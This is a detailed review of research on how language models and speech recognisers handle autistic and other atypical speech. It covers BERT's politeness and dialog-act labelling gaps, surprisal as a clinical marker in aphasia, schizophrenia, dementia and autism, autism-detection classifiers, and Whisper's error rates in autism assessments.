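Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of a correct label, and $A_j$ is 1 if the speaker is autistic and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ is the difference between the groups in log odds, so $e^\beta$ is the odds ratio. The last term, $u_j$, is the speaker intercept, which lets each person be easier or harder to label than the average for their group. A regression that combines a group effect with such intercepts is called a mixed-effects regression.

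Liu and colleagues ran the regression with and without the speaker intercept. Without it, the regression treats all 4,937 participant utterances as independent evidence, even though one person with an unusual habit can produce a hundred similar errors. With it, the regression in effect compares 16 people with 9 people. The intervals below were calculated from their coefficients and test statistics.

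| Label | Speaker intercept | β | Odds ratio | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | No | −0.31 | 0.73 | 0.61 to 0.88 |
| Politeness | Yes | −0.32 | 0.73 | 0.53 to 0.99 |
| Dialog act | No | −0.38 | 0.68 | 0.60 to 0.78 |
| Dialog act | Yes | −0.32 | 0.73 | 0.54 to 0.97 |

The odds ratio of 0.73 means that the odds of BERT labelling a dialog act correctly were 27% lower for autistic participants, not that its accuracy was 27% lower. BERT labelled 78% of non-autistic participants' dialog acts correctly, which is odds of 78 to 22, or about 3.5. Multiplying by 0.73 gives about 2.6, which corresponds to an accuracy of 72%, close to the 73% measured for autistic participants.

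Adding the intercept did not change the estimate for politeness but made it far less certain. The intervals for politeness and dialog acts now both stop just short of 1, with p-values of about 0.05 and 0.03. The team tested four labels, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The study is therefore weak evidence of a gap for autistic adults in general, although it shows that BERT did worse on the utterances of these 16 people.

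Liu and colleagues suggested that "certain individuals" might be driving the difference, and connected this with how much autistic people's language varies. They published no accuracy figures for individual speakers, so readers cannot tell whether BERT did slightly worse with most of the 16 or much worse with two or three.

### What BERT got wrong

The researchers looked through the errors on autistic participants' speech and printed three of them.

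| Utterance | Annotators' label | BERT's label |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't mean to have you turn the map around" (in part) | Politeness 3 | Politeness 2 |
| "Oh yeah that's right okay yeah that's that's smart" | Politeness 3 | Politeness 2 |
| "We're going to go past the duck" | Command | Providing information |

In the first, the participant apologises for his directions and explains that this is how he thinks. In the second, the participant praises something the partner has just said. The researchers found many utterances of both kinds among the autistic participants and few among the non-autistic participants. In each case BERT gave the neutral rating, as expected of a classifier that detects no familiar sign of politeness.

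The duck example is more instructive. Only one participant gave directions with "we", which softened them. The annotators easily recognised these as commands, but BERT consistently got them wrong. The sentence is ordinary English, except perhaps for the word "duck", so a language model could assign it a fairly low surprisal and still misjudge its function. Taken literally, it gives information about where the two are going.

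To label it correctly, the model needed training examples in which people used such sentences to give commands. Holding out this participant's conversation removed every example of the habit from the training set, whereas a habit shared by several speakers would have stayed in. Holding out conversations is the right way to test how a program will handle a new person, but it makes the model more likely to mislabel any habit that only one speaker has, even when the words are ordinary.

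The annotators also had more context, because their instructions for dialog acts told them to consider the surrounding utterances, while BERT received only the one immediately before. An annotator who has followed the route through several turns of conversation knows that the partner is supposed to move past the duck.

These examples fit an explanation in Liu and colleagues' abstract, that autistic speakers use a wider range of strategies for the same social purpose. A training set of 24 conversations will therefore include fewer of the strategies that the next autistic speaker uses. This might also explain why the gap appeared on some labels and not others. Whoever is speaking, informativeness depends heavily on whether an utterance contains a place name or an object, and uncertainty on words such as "um" and "I guess". Politeness and commands can take many more forms. But the researchers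 did not count how many errors were of each kind, so the only support for this explanation is three examples and the word "many".

### Whether the pretraining text was to blame

Every group comparison in the paper uses BERT models pretrained in the same way, so an effect of the pretraining text can't be separated from an effect of the fine-tuning examples, the labels or the conversations themselves. Testing whether the pretraining text matters would require giving the same fine-tuning and the same test to models pretrained on different corpora.

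The description of the training text is also partly wrong. According to Devlin and colleagues, the original BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words from novels and Wikipedia articles, with no news corpus. The term "web data" is reasonable, since Wikipedia is on the web.

The team may not have used the original English model, since their paper mentions only "BERT" and the toolkit's default parameters. Van der Goot and colleagues chose those defaults by running tests with multilingual BERT, which Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (cased)* describes as pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. *MaChAmp at SemEval-2022 Tasks 2, 3, 4, 6, 10, 11, and 12* (van der Goot, 2022) explains that multilingual BERT was also the baseline when the toolkit's main author entered a competition with default settings in the same year. The team therefore probably used multilingual BERT, though the toolkit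 accepts other models. If so, the model had learned only from encyclopedia articles, without even the dialogue in novels. This would have prepared it poorly for conversations about a map, but equally poorly for both groups of participants.

The phrase "news and web data" may have come from the earlier paper. It fits two older ways of representing words that Yang and colleagues also tried, one trained on Google News and the other on Wikipedia and Gigaword, an archive of newswire text.

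That paper also tested a small neural network that had no pretraining and learned only from the conversations. Its F1 on politeness was 0.86, against 0.87 for the model that used BERT. If this network had shown the same gap between autistic and non-autistic speakers, then the gap could arise without pretraining on Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues reported the network's accuracy only for all speakers together, so we can't compare its gap with the BERT model's, which would have been the most useful comparison.

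Variety within the autistic group seems a more plausible reason for BERT's trouble with that group than a shortage of fine-tuning data. Non-autistic people produced two thirds of the utterances in that data, but this figure includes the partners, who had a different role in the map task. Among the participants, who gave the directions, autistic people produced 63% of the utterances. If only the amount of labelled speech in the same role mattered, BERT should have done better with the autistic group.

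BERT also labelled the dialog acts of non-autistic partners less accurately when they were talking to autistic participants, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation based only on autistic language. Without a speaker intercept, the coefficient for partners was −0.22 (an odds ratio of 0.80), and the researchers report that no effect for partners survived once they added the intercept. The effect is weaker than the one for participants (−0.38, also without the intercept), but not clearly so. The two coefficients differ by 0.16, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.10 if the estimates are independent. Even an analysis that counts every utterance as separate evidence therefore can't establish that BERT's accuracy gap was larger for autistic participants than for their partners.

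Some of that may come from including the preceding utterance as context. A partner's utterance usually follows one by the participant, so the model's input often included autistic speech when it labelled the partner's reply. Without the preceding utterance, accuracy for the partners was 78% in conversations with autistic participants and 79% in the others; with it, accuracy was 78% and 80%. Part of the apparent gap between speakers could also come from differences between the conversations. If a pair gets lost on the map more often, both people will produce more half-finished directions and corrections, which are harder to classify no matter who says them.

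### Whose politeness counts

All of these figures are calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. The annotation guide defines politeness by agreeableness, positivity and willingness to compromise, and it gives a low rating to bluntly phrased commands. An autistic participant who prefers directness and says "go left" to be clear therefore gets the lowest score, and a model that predicts that score is counted as correct.

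In both printed examples of politeness errors, however, the annotators gave the autistic speaker the highest rating and BERT did not. In Yang and colleagues' version, the annotators also rated autistic participants as more polite on average than non-autistic ones in the map task, by a few hundredths of a point. These ratings show no sign that the annotators were generally harsh towards autistic speech. BERT failed to recognise courtesy that non-specialist students could hear, which is an error whether one regards autistic communication as impaired or as different.

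Even if annotators are no harsher on autistic speakers, their labels can cause a gap by being less consistent for that group. Suppose annotators agree on 95% of non-autistic utterances and 90% of autistic ones. A model will then appear to do worse with the autistic group, even if it has learned the rules equally well for both, because more of the labels used to score it are doubtful. The researchers published agreement only for the whole corpus, but separate figures for the two groups would be easy to calculate from the existing ratings.

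Recruiting autistic annotators would not produce an undisputed standard either. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026), two autistic adults judged whether 100 sentences from Reddit were hostile to autistic people, and disagreed on 52 of them. Whether a sentence is hostile to autistic people is a more contentious question than whether a direction on a map is polite. Even so, the choice of annotators can change which model looks accurate. *Beyond Keywords* (2025) found that language models of that year reproduced the labels of people with biased attitudes better than those of autistic people.

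### How the explanation spread

In their introduction, Liu and colleagues wrote that their results "point to" a bias in models trained on news and web text. In their conclusion, they were more careful about the cause, describing the text that such models handle well as written by "(presumably)" neurotypical people. They also extended the warning to any atypical language, though their study did not include people with aphasia, dementia or any condition other than autism.

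Two years later, Probol and Mieskes summarised the paper in their survey of autism detection. They wrote that the bias from news and web text "might be" a reason for the poor results, but did not mention that the experiment had not tested this or that BERT was not trained on news. They also wrote that the model did "much worse" with autistic participants. The original abstract has "significantly worse", in the statistical sense, and the difference was four points of F1 on two of the four labels. In the survey's main table, they generalised the finding, writing that large language models do not model atypical language very well.

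The survey does not mention that two labels showed no significant gap, that the other two were barely significant once the regression allowed for individual speakers, or that the partners' speech showed a similar pattern. It does usefully point out that the paper gives no breakdown of participants by sex. Autism research recruits far more men than women, and the published figures don't show whether this corpus has the same imbalance.

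There is no known published replication with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work addresses different questions. *Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?* (2026) uses language models to score transcripts of a standard autism assessment, drawn from recordings of minors rather than conversations between adults. The Reddit studies examine what people write about autism, not how autistic people talk.

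A current model could read the whole conversation instead of two utterances. It could also work from the annotators' written guidelines without fine-tuning, so it would not matter if a habit appeared only in the held-out conversation. It might well recognise that the duck is a landmark and that the sentence is an instruction. We don't know whether the gap would close, but testing this would not require a new corpus. Liu and colleagues planned to release their annotations to researchers who have completed training in work with human subjects.

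## Unpredictable speech as a clinical sign in dementia, aphasia, schizophrenia and autism

Clinical researchers treat a language model's poor fit to atypical speech as a measurement of the speaker. The usual reasoning, given by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *The structure of spontaneous speech changes in Alzheimer’s disease*, is that language models have learned mostly from neurotypical people, so higher perplexity means that speech is further from the norm and possibly abnormal. The argument about distributional bias has the same premise, but its conclusion is that the corpus causes the poor fit, whereas clinical researchers attribute it to the patient's condition.

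Researchers record patients and healthy controls doing the same task, often describing a drawing of two children stealing cookies while their mother washes dishes. They transcribe the recordings and use a language model to calculate the surprisal of every word. Then they average the surprisal for each speaker and compare the groups, ideally after adjusting for age, education and how much each person said.

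This requires a model that reveals the probability of words the researcher supplies, so most teams use small open models. Nearly all the models below have eight billion parameters or fewer, and all are much less capable than the leading models of December 2026.

### Aphasia and schizophrenia

The method works most clearly in aphasia. Cong, LaCroix and Lee (2024), in *Clinical efficacy of pre-trained large language models through the lens of aphasia*, used recordings of 441 people with aphasia and 341 controls retelling Cinderella. They give three examples scored by GPT-2.

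| Utterance | Speaker | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| "and they get married and live happily ever after" | Control | 3.04 |
| "okay let's something there to get everybody around it" | Aphasia | 6.26 |
| "very nice, little girl and her bag and" | Aphasia | 6.86 |

The control's sentence is an especially predictable example because it ends in one of the most familiar phrases in English, but the difference held across the sample. A classifier that used only GPT-2's surprisal identified the speaker's group with 71% accuracy on held-out data. Accuracy rose to 88% with Mistral-7B, a larger model from 2023, and to 92% with five models together.

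Surprisal was higher in people with more severe aphasia, and higher in Broca's aphasia, where speech is halting and lacks many grammatical words, than in Wernicke's aphasia, where speech is fluent but often makes little sense. Average surprisal therefore seems to reflect broken grammar more than confused content. Some of the effect may come from length, because people who spoke in shorter utterances had much higher scores. A model has little context at the start of an utterance, so if it scores each one separately, short utterances will get high surprisal even when the words are ordinary.

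In *Tracking the dynamic breakdown of contextual coherence in schizophrenia using language models*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by tracking surprisal token by token. They recorded 249 patients and 159 controls in South Korea doing eight speaking tasks each, and scored up to 100 tokens per task with two Korean models. They left out the first ten tokens, where surprisal was highest for everyone, and adjusted for age, sex, education and the amount said.

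Both models gave patients higher average surprisal when they talked about their past week, their daily routine or something they had watched. The models' results agreed less when patients described pictures, perhaps because a picture keeps a speaker on topic. In the everyday stories, the stretches where both models separated the groups fell between tokens 37 and 77, a few sentences in. Ryu and colleagues conclude that patients start normally and then lose track of what they are saying. One model's results don't fit that account very well, because it separated the groups from token 11, the first one analysed, in the story about the past week. The later positions also exclude anyone who had already stopped talking.

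The older model, Polyglot-ko, separated the groups over longer stretches than the newer Kanana. Ryu and colleagues suggest that Polyglot-ko learned from more formal documents and so represents a stricter norm, while Kanana's training for conversational fluency might make disorganised speech look normal. They call this explanation speculative. The models also differ in size and age, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training text.

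Evidence from English is much weaker. Premananth and Espy-Wilson (2025), in *A Computational Approach to Analyzing Disrupted Language in Schizophrenia*, used GPT-2 to measure surprisal in interviews with 39 people, some with schizophrenia and some without. The average sentence scored 50.98 for patients and 50.45 for controls, and they report no significance test. They summed the surprisal of the words in each sentence instead of averaging it, so longer sentences score higher. If each word added four units, the whole difference could be explained by patients' sentences being an eighth of a word longer on average. Scores were also higher in people with more severe symptoms, but sentence length could affect that result too.

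### When illness makes speech more predictable

The results for Alzheimer's disease are less straightforward. Jiang and colleagues used Mistral-7B to score descriptions of the cookie picture by 148 English-speaking patients and 143 controls. They also used a Greek model built on Mistral to score descriptions of a different picture by 26 patients and 28 controls. In both languages, the patients' raw perplexity was lower than the controls'.

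The patients repeated themselves more, and repeated words are easy to predict. When the researchers adjusted for the variety of each speaker's vocabulary, perplexity became higher in patients, but the difference was significant only in English (p = 0.006) and was far from significant in Greek (p = 0.96). The abstract mentions only the increase.

The adjusted figure estimates whether patients would be less predictable than controls whose vocabulary was equally varied. That may be useful for studying the disease, though a shrinking vocabulary is itself one of its symptoms. The raw figure is the relevant one for judging whether language models handle atypical speech poorly, and by that measure Mistral predicted the patients' words at least as well as the controls'.

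Other evidence also suggests that less predictable language can be a sign of health. The novelist Iris Murdoch developed Alzheimer's disease late in life, and her later writing was more predictable to a language model than her earlier work. *Structural Cerebral Correlates of Perplexity* compared autobiographical interviews with brain scans from a population-based study. People whose speech was less predictable (had higher perplexity) had larger volumes in two brain regions involved in language and memory.

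Cohen and Pakhomov (2020), in *A Tale of Two Perplexities*, explain why a single score can mislead. Using cookie-picture transcripts from 169 people with dementia and 99 controls, they trained one small neural network on the patients' speech and another on the controls'. Both networks were of a type older than today's language models. They tested the networks on transcripts from people whose speech was not in either network's training data.

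They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient's transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen control's. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Perplexity under the control network gave an AUC of 0.80, and perplexity under the dementia network gave 0.64. The difference between the two perplexities gave 0.92, which matched an earlier study.

An invented example shows how the subtraction helps.

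| Speaker | Perplexity, control network | Perplexity, dementia network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with a taste for rare words | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| Patient who says "she" and "thing" | 60 | 40 | +20 |

The control network alone can't distinguish these two people, because both are unusual by its standard. The dementia network shows that only one of them is unusual in the way patients are.

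To find out what the networks had learned, Cohen and Pakhomov gave them six versions of a description in which other researchers had replaced specific words with more common ones, such as "mother" with "woman" and then "she". Perplexity was higher under the dementia network when few words had been replaced, but higher under the control network when many had. Cohen and Pakhomov found the same association with word frequency in the real transcripts after adjusting for age, education and length.

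This may explain why a control network trained on picture descriptions and a general model such as Mistral give opposite results. A general model predicts "thing" easily because the word is common in English, but healthy people describing this picture tend to say "stool" or "cookie jar". Cohen and Pakhomov report a similar contrast in earlier work on frontotemporal dementia. Scores from a model trained on healthy people's descriptions of the picture differed significantly between controls and people with one form of the disease, while scores from a model trained on general conversation did not separate patients from controls.

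The two-network study is also better evidence about training text than the BERT study. Cohen and Pakhomov kept the network's design the same and changed whose speech it learned from, and this changed which speakers it predicted relatively well. So in this small setting, the training text caused a difference in fit. We can't tell from this result how large the effect would be in a model trained on trillions of words, or whether a worse fit leads to more mistakes in interpretation. The patients were also about eight years older on average than the comparison group and had two years less education, so the networks may have learned partly from those differences.

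### Surprisal in autistic speech

*Classification of atypical language in autism* (Prud'hommeaux, Roark and colleagues, 2011) is the most direct study of surprisal in autism. The researchers transcribed autism assessments of 50 children aged 4 to 8. Twenty were autistic, 17 were typically developing and 13 had a developmental language disorder, meaning delayed or impaired language without a comparable delay in other areas. The researchers used language models trained on adults' telephone conversations. One used only the preceding word, and another used the grammatical structure of the sentence so far.

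All the measures of surprisal, and the related measure of cross-entropy for words, differed significantly between autistic and typically developing children, but the paper doesn't report which group scored higher. None of the measures distinguished autistic children from those with a language disorder, and 15 of the 20 autistic children met at least one criterion for such a disorder. Surprisal may therefore have reflected language difficulties that many autistic people don't have. The typically developing children also had an average IQ of 126, compared with 109 in the autistic group, and may have sounded more like the adults on the telephone.

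Nobody seems to have published a comparison of surprisal in autistic and non-autistic adults' speech using a recent language model. The closest study, *Computational Phenomenology of Temporal Experience in Autism* (Dudzic, Drożdż and colleagues, 2026), used books instead of speech. Dudzic and colleagues took the first 18 sentences of each of 104 autobiographies by autistic authors and used GPT-3, a model from 2020, to measure how much the earlier sentences help to predict the next one once the topic is known. The average was 0.57, close to the value of just over 0.6 that an earlier study found for people's accounts of real events. They conclude that the measure shows no pattern specific to autism, but they had no matching set of autobiographies by non-autistic authors, and published books have usually been edited.

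Autistic speech could have higher or lower surprisal than other speech, since invented words should raise it and repetition should lower it. But *Evaluating Atypical Language in Autism Using Automated Language Measures* compared 96 autistic young people with 73 others on seven measures, and only the share of repeated speech did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.07). *Say that again* measured repeated words and grammar in young autistic children's conversation, and stresses that their speech was complex and went well beyond echolalia.

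### Classifiers that detect autism from text

Researchers can train a classifier on labelled texts without a theory about surprisal, because it learns whatever distinguishes the texts. They hope this will make diagnosis earlier and cheaper. *Autism Detection in Children* (Themistocleous, Andreou and Peristeri, 2024), a study of Greek children's stories, notes that children in Greece are diagnosed at about six on average, and two years later in poorer or minority families.

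*Predicting autism from written narratives using deep neural networks* (Chojnicka and Wawer, 2025) uses the largest set of texts here, 363 essays from Poland's national exam for eighth-graders, 195 by autistic pupils and 168 by others. (The abstract gives the first figure as 193, which doesn't add up to 363.) The best of seven set-ups, a fine-tuned Polish version of GPT-2, correctly classified 89% of essays, including 91% of those by autistic pupils and 87% of the rest. Three psychologists experienced in diagnosing autism read 45 of the essays and did little better than chance, and they barely agreed with one another.

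Those figures come from a sample that was more than half autistic. Chojnicka and Wawer cite a worldwide estimate of 1% for autism prevalence. At that rate, 10,000 pupils would include 100 who are autistic. The program would flag 91 of them and 1,287 of the other 9,900, so about 93% of the pupils flagged would not be autistic. The researchers say the method is far from clinical use but suggest it for screening and large population studies.

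Small samples also make overfitting likely. A program overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training examples that don't hold for other people. Cohen and Pakhomov mention a dementia classifier whose AUC was 0.82 with hand-designed features and 0.93 with the best 1,000 of 16,903 candidates. Even if none of those candidates were related to dementia, about 845 would pass a significance test at the conventional 5% level by chance. Prud'hommeaux and colleagues took a smaller risk of the same kind. Their best accuracy in distinguishing autistic from typically developing children, 68%, came from features selected because they differed between those same children.

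Chojnicka and Wawer tested their models only on essays left out of training, which guards against the crudest overfitting but not against a difference between the groups that runs through the whole dataset. Autistic pupils in Poland receive their own version of the exam, as *Analysis of Autistic Adolescents’ Essays Using Computer Techniques* also describes. It asked them to imagine travelling through time into the world of a set book, while the other pupils had to write about meeting a character from one. A program that learned to tell these two topics apart would appear to detect autism.

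The researchers acknowledge this, but reply that the psychologists noticed no difference between the essays that they could attribute to the task, and that the two groups used personal pronouns at similar rates. Neither reply is strong, because the psychologists also missed whatever the models were using, and a different question could change many things besides pronouns. The autistic pupils' essays were also shorter, and 25 of them were typed, compared with 2 in the other group. Chojnicka and Wawer don't know which features their models relied on. The 89% result is good evidence that the two sets of essays differ, but not that autism causes the difference. Giving both groups the same question would resolve much of this uncertainty.

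### Telling groups apart without understanding them

A program could detect autistic writers perfectly and still misinterpret what they write, because detection is an easier task. Suppose each sentence of a story is 1.1 times as likely to come from an autistic writer as from a non-autistic one. Starting from even odds, one sentence raises the probability that the writer is autistic to only 52%. Thirty such sentences, if independent, multiply the odds by about 17 and raise the probability to 95%. The program can therefore classify the writer with high confidence without having learned what any of the sentences mean.

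Interpretation can't rely on large numbers of sentences in this way, because each sentence has to be understood by itself. One child in Prud'hommeaux and colleagues' study said "He's flying in a lily-pond". The researchers could not tell whether the child had misunderstood "in" or had said "flying" for "swimming", and noted that nobody could without the context. One of the tasks was to tell a story from a picture book. If the picture showed a frog flying over a pond, "flying" was the right word. High surprisal would mark the sentence as odd whichever explanation was correct, but would not show which one was.

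This is why a high detection score is consistent with the errors Liu and colleagues found. Their BERT models had to recognise a command or a courtesy from one or two utterances. A group label might help a model choose between interpretations, but only if the model had also learned how people in that group use such sentences.

### What else raises the score

A high score can have causes unrelated to a diagnosis. The speaker may use a dialect that is rare in the corpus or talk about an unusual topic, the transcriber may have kept every false start, or the model may be poor. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019), which compared languages rather than patients, notes that high surprisal can reflect a model's "failure to anticipate" words that were predictable.

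Researchers mainly reply that they compare groups under the same conditions. If everyone describes the same picture and one team transcribes all the recordings, topic and transcription should affect both groups alike. Ryu and colleagues also adjusted for education, though they accept that some of its effect may remain. This is a reasonable defence of an average difference between well-matched groups, but it doesn't apply to one person in a clinic, because comparison with a control group doesn't remove the effect of that person's dialect.

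Cong and colleagues found that surprisal correlates with the severity of aphasia. There is no obvious reason for a speaker's dialect to get stronger as aphasia gets worse, so this suggests that surprisal does measure something about the condition, even if the correlation partly reflects shorter utterances. In Alzheimer's disease, however, Jiang and colleagues found no significant relationship between perplexity and patients' scores on a standard cognitive test.

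Cong and colleagues found some evidence that high surprisal doesn't mainly reflect the limitations of the language model. Scores from their five models were strongly correlated, and the largest model was the best at detecting aphasia. If the scores mainly reflected the weakness of small models, the groups would probably become harder to separate as models improved. But the five models learned from broadly similar kinds of text, so they could all handle the same kinds of language poorly. Cohen and Pakhomov's second network addresses this problem better, because anything that makes a transcript equally hard for both networks largely cancels out. However, their method needs many transcripts from the patient group, which autism research lacks.

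Differences in transcription make these studies hard to compare. Cohen and Pakhomov deleted every "um" and "ah", Jiang and colleagues relied on an automatic speech recogniser, and Ryu's team corrected automatic transcripts by hand while keeping features they considered clinically relevant. Winn, Cotterell and Chodroff (2026), in *Estimating Surprisal from the Speech Signal*, avoid transcripts by using a model trained on sound. Because people can pronounce the same word in many ways, they generate many spoken versions of it and combine the probabilities. For words, this combined surprisal predicted how much listeners' pupils widened better than the surprisal of a single pronunciation did. They did not test the method on patients' speech, where an unfamiliar accent or unusual rhythm might itself raise the score.

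## Speech recognition in autism assessments

A speech recogniser can replace unusual wording with common wording before researchers analyse the transcript.

### How a recogniser chooses words

Older recognisers had one part that matched audio to speech sounds and another that estimated which sequences of words were likely, as Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) explain in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*. In the standard formula, the recogniser picks the words $W$ that maximise the product of two probabilities:

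$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W \; P(\text{audio} \mid W) \times P(W)$$

The first probability measures how well the sound fits the words, and the second measures how likely the words are regardless of the sound. Suppose a child says "headly", a translation of the word Asperger recorded. With invented numbers, the sound might fit "headly" 20 times as well as it fits "deadly", but "deadly" might be 1,000 times as probable at that point in the sentence. The combined score for "deadly" would then be 50 times higher, so the system would transcribe "deadly" instead of the child's word.

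Whisper, an open speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, is a single neural network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts up to 30 seconds of audio into lists of numbers. The decoder produces the transcript one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on both the audio and the tokens before it. *Kid-Whisper* (Attia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the decoder as an "audio-conditional language model". Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, and how much of that came from autistic speakers is unknown.

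One child in their data ended a sentence with "is plain the salt", which Whisper transcribed as "is plain dissolved". Whisper also left out another child's two false starts before "turned into a magnet". Harrington and colleagues used a variant of Whisper on recordings of young British men, and it changed "for long time" to "for a long time". Neither study was about autism. An autistic speaker's unusual preposition or reversed pronoun could disappear from a transcript in the same way, but none of the studies below counted how often that happens.

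The usual measure of accuracy is word error rate. It adds up the substituted, deleted and inserted words and divides by the number of words the person said:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Harrington and colleagues illustrate it with a speaker who says "I was at home".

| Transcript | Error | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| He was at home | One substitution | 1/4 = 25% |
| I was home | One deletion | 1/4 = 25% |
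| I was not at home | One insertion | 1/4 = 25% |

The rates are equal, although only the second transcript keeps the meaning. Because insertions count, a rate can exceed 100%.

### Children and clinicians in diagnostic sessions

Ashvin, Lahiri and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models for ASR on Child-Adult Conversations*, tested several recognisers on 165 sessions of the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), in which a clinician plays and talks with a child. The children were aged 3 to 13. Eighty-six were autistic, 78 had another diagnosis, most often attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and one had none. They used about 17 hours of speech from two interview-style parts of the sessions.

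Whisper large-v3, a version from 2023, did best, with a word error rate of 55.78% for the children and 25.96% for the adults. The worst recogniser had rates of 92.63% and 67.01%. These results are now out of date. Harrington and colleagues report that the leading systems of 2026 average about 4.4% on a public leaderboard, but that figure doesn't show how well they would do in these sessions.

The team did not report autistic children separately, so the 30-point difference between children and adults does not measure an effect of autism. Part of the difference probably arose because the team cut the recordings into single utterances. Whisper made the most errors on one-word utterances, and children's utterances were generally shorter. Without context, a recogniser cannot tell "to" from "two". In a large set of recordings from school pupils in science tutoring, Attia and colleagues found that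 removing recordings of one or two words lowered the error rate on their test set from 22.3% to 14.2%.

Ashvin and colleagues then fine-tuned Whisper on about 12 hours of the sessions and tested it on the other 5. No child appeared in both sets. They trained one version only on the adults' speech and another only on the children's.

| Speech used for fine-tuning | Error for children | Error for adults |
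|---|---|---|
| None | 54.04% | 26.53% |
| Adults' | 46.01% | 13.09% |
| Children's | 46.26% | 13.20% |

Whisper recognized the children's speech equally well whether it was fine-tuned on recordings of the children or of the adults. The children's recordings should have helped more if Whisper had mainly lacked examples of how these children talk. Ashvin and colleagues suggest that the model learned the characteristics of the recording channel, such as the microphone and the room. It could also have learned the transcribers' conventions or the topics that clinicians ask about. Fine-tuning halved the error for adults but cut the children's by only 15%, so the gap between them widened from 27.5 points to 32.9.

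Attia and colleagues' results with non-clinical children have a similar complication. They fine-tuned a medium-sized Whisper on the tutoring recordings and tested it on spontaneous speech from a different collection. Error fell from 31.85% to 25.56%, which suggests that training on more children's speech does help. It fell further, to 16.53%, when they added the second collection's recordings of children reading aloud to the training data. Those recordings shared the test's recording conditions and possibly some of its speakers, so the extra gain may have little to do with children's speech in general.

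### Error and the severity of autistic traits

In January 2026, Xu, Feng and colleagues compared children within the clinical group in *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions*. They fine-tuned Whisper to transcribe speech and label who spoke and when. They used ADOS sessions with 180 children from the same two clinics as the 2024 test, training on one clinic's recordings and testing on the other's.

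They grouped the test sessions by age and by the child's calibrated severity score, which rates the autistic behaviours a clinician observed from 1 to 10. These are the error rates for the children's speech with the larger Whisper model:

| Age | Score 1 to 3 | Score 6 to 10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or younger | 33.3% (40 sessions) | 42.0% (22 sessions) | 8.7 points |
| Over 8 | 32.8% (68 sessions) | 38.8% (20 sessions) | 6.0 points |

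The measure is slightly stricter than ordinary word error rate because it also counts words the model attributed to the wrong speaker. These mistakes added only about one point on average across children and adults, so they are unlikely to explain the pattern. The smaller Whisper model showed a similar pattern, with differences of 5.1 and 6.3 points.

Xu and colleagues conclude that severity is "a primary factor" in how hard a child's speech is to recognise, but their data show only a fairly uncertain association. They give no margins of error for these four groups, and the 42 high-scoring sessions may come from as few as 21 children, since each child could contribute two. *Use of Automation Technologies and Data Mining in Speech Recognition for Autism*, a review by Mao and Zhu (2026), cites a classroom study in which Whisper's median error also rose with severity, from about 5% for children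 with mild autism to 23% for those with moderate autism.

Age explains little of the difference in Xu and colleagues' table, because the gap appears in both age bands and the bands themselves barely differ. Recording quality probably doesn't explain it either, since the test sessions came from one clinic and followed one protocol. But a high-scoring child might speak less clearly, more quietly, in shorter utterances or with less usual wording, and the study can't separate these effects. None of these studies had another person read the children's exact words aloud under the same conditions. If the error stayed high in such a test, the wording would be the cause, and if it fell, the cause would be the children's voices or pronunciation.

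Xu and colleagues also did not compare autistic children with typically developing children of the same age. Most of the non-autistic children in the sessions had ADHD, a language disorder or a psychiatric condition, any of which might affect speech. The study included typically developing children aged 3 to 5, recorded separately during play. The speech recognition error rate was 48.4% for these children and 35.0% for the children in the ADOS sessions. But the typically developing children were younger, their recordings were noisier and their reference transcripts were less accurate, so the comparison mainly shows that these differences can outweigh any effect of diagnosis.

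Most children at the training clinic were autistic, so a shortage of autistic speech in the fine-tuning data is not an obvious explanation either. (According to a later passage in the paper, the test children were at that clinic, which contradicts the paper's description of the data.) But the five hours of training speech, including the clinicians', are very little compared with what Whisper had already learned from.

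### What makes one speaker harder than another

Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features*, examined individual differences. They used the same recordings as Harrington and colleagues, with five minutes of speech from each of 13 men aged 19 to 29 with regional English accents, made in a quiet room with good microphones. The average error rate was 9.88%, but the men's individual rates ranged from 3.06% to 32.39%. The study did not examine autism.

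Filled pauses ("uh" and "um") caused few errors. The recogniser, a version of Whisper designed to keep hesitations, transcribed 93% of them correctly. It was less accurate when speakers repeated or broke off a phrase (73 to 78% correct) and much less accurate when they repeated or broke off a word (30 to 56%). The man with the most disfluencies had an average error rate because most of his disfluencies were filled pauses.

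Clear articulation seemed to matter more than speed. The two fastest talkers had the most errors, but the man with the fewest errors also spoke fairly fast and articulated precisely. Both men with markedly lax articulation, whose tongue and lips tended to fall short of their targets, had high error rates. The man with the highest error rate spoke fast, with lax articulation and many broken words. No single feature predicted errors across all 13 men, and the researchers mainly attributed one man's errors to his accent.

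Some autistic children repeat words or speak indistinctly, which could contribute to the gap that Xu and colleagues found. One speaker can also noticeably shift a small group's average. Leaving out the worst case would lower the average for the 13 men from almost 10% to about 8%, and two or three such children could account for much of a difference between groups of 20 sessions.

### Clinical measures from imperfect transcripts

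Some clinical measures remain reliable even when a transcript contains many wrong words. Xu and colleagues calculated speech measures for 84 children from both automatic and human transcripts. The two versions had a correlation of 0.97 for words per minute and 0.89 for average words per utterance. Substitutions don't change the word count, and insertions partly offset deletions. Classifiers used for diagnosis can also tolerate transcription errors. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2024), a program for detecting Alzheimer's disease reached the same conclusion from automatic and manual transcripts in 40 of 48 cases, and different conclusions in the other eight. The most frequent errors were in common function words, which carry little information about the picture being described.

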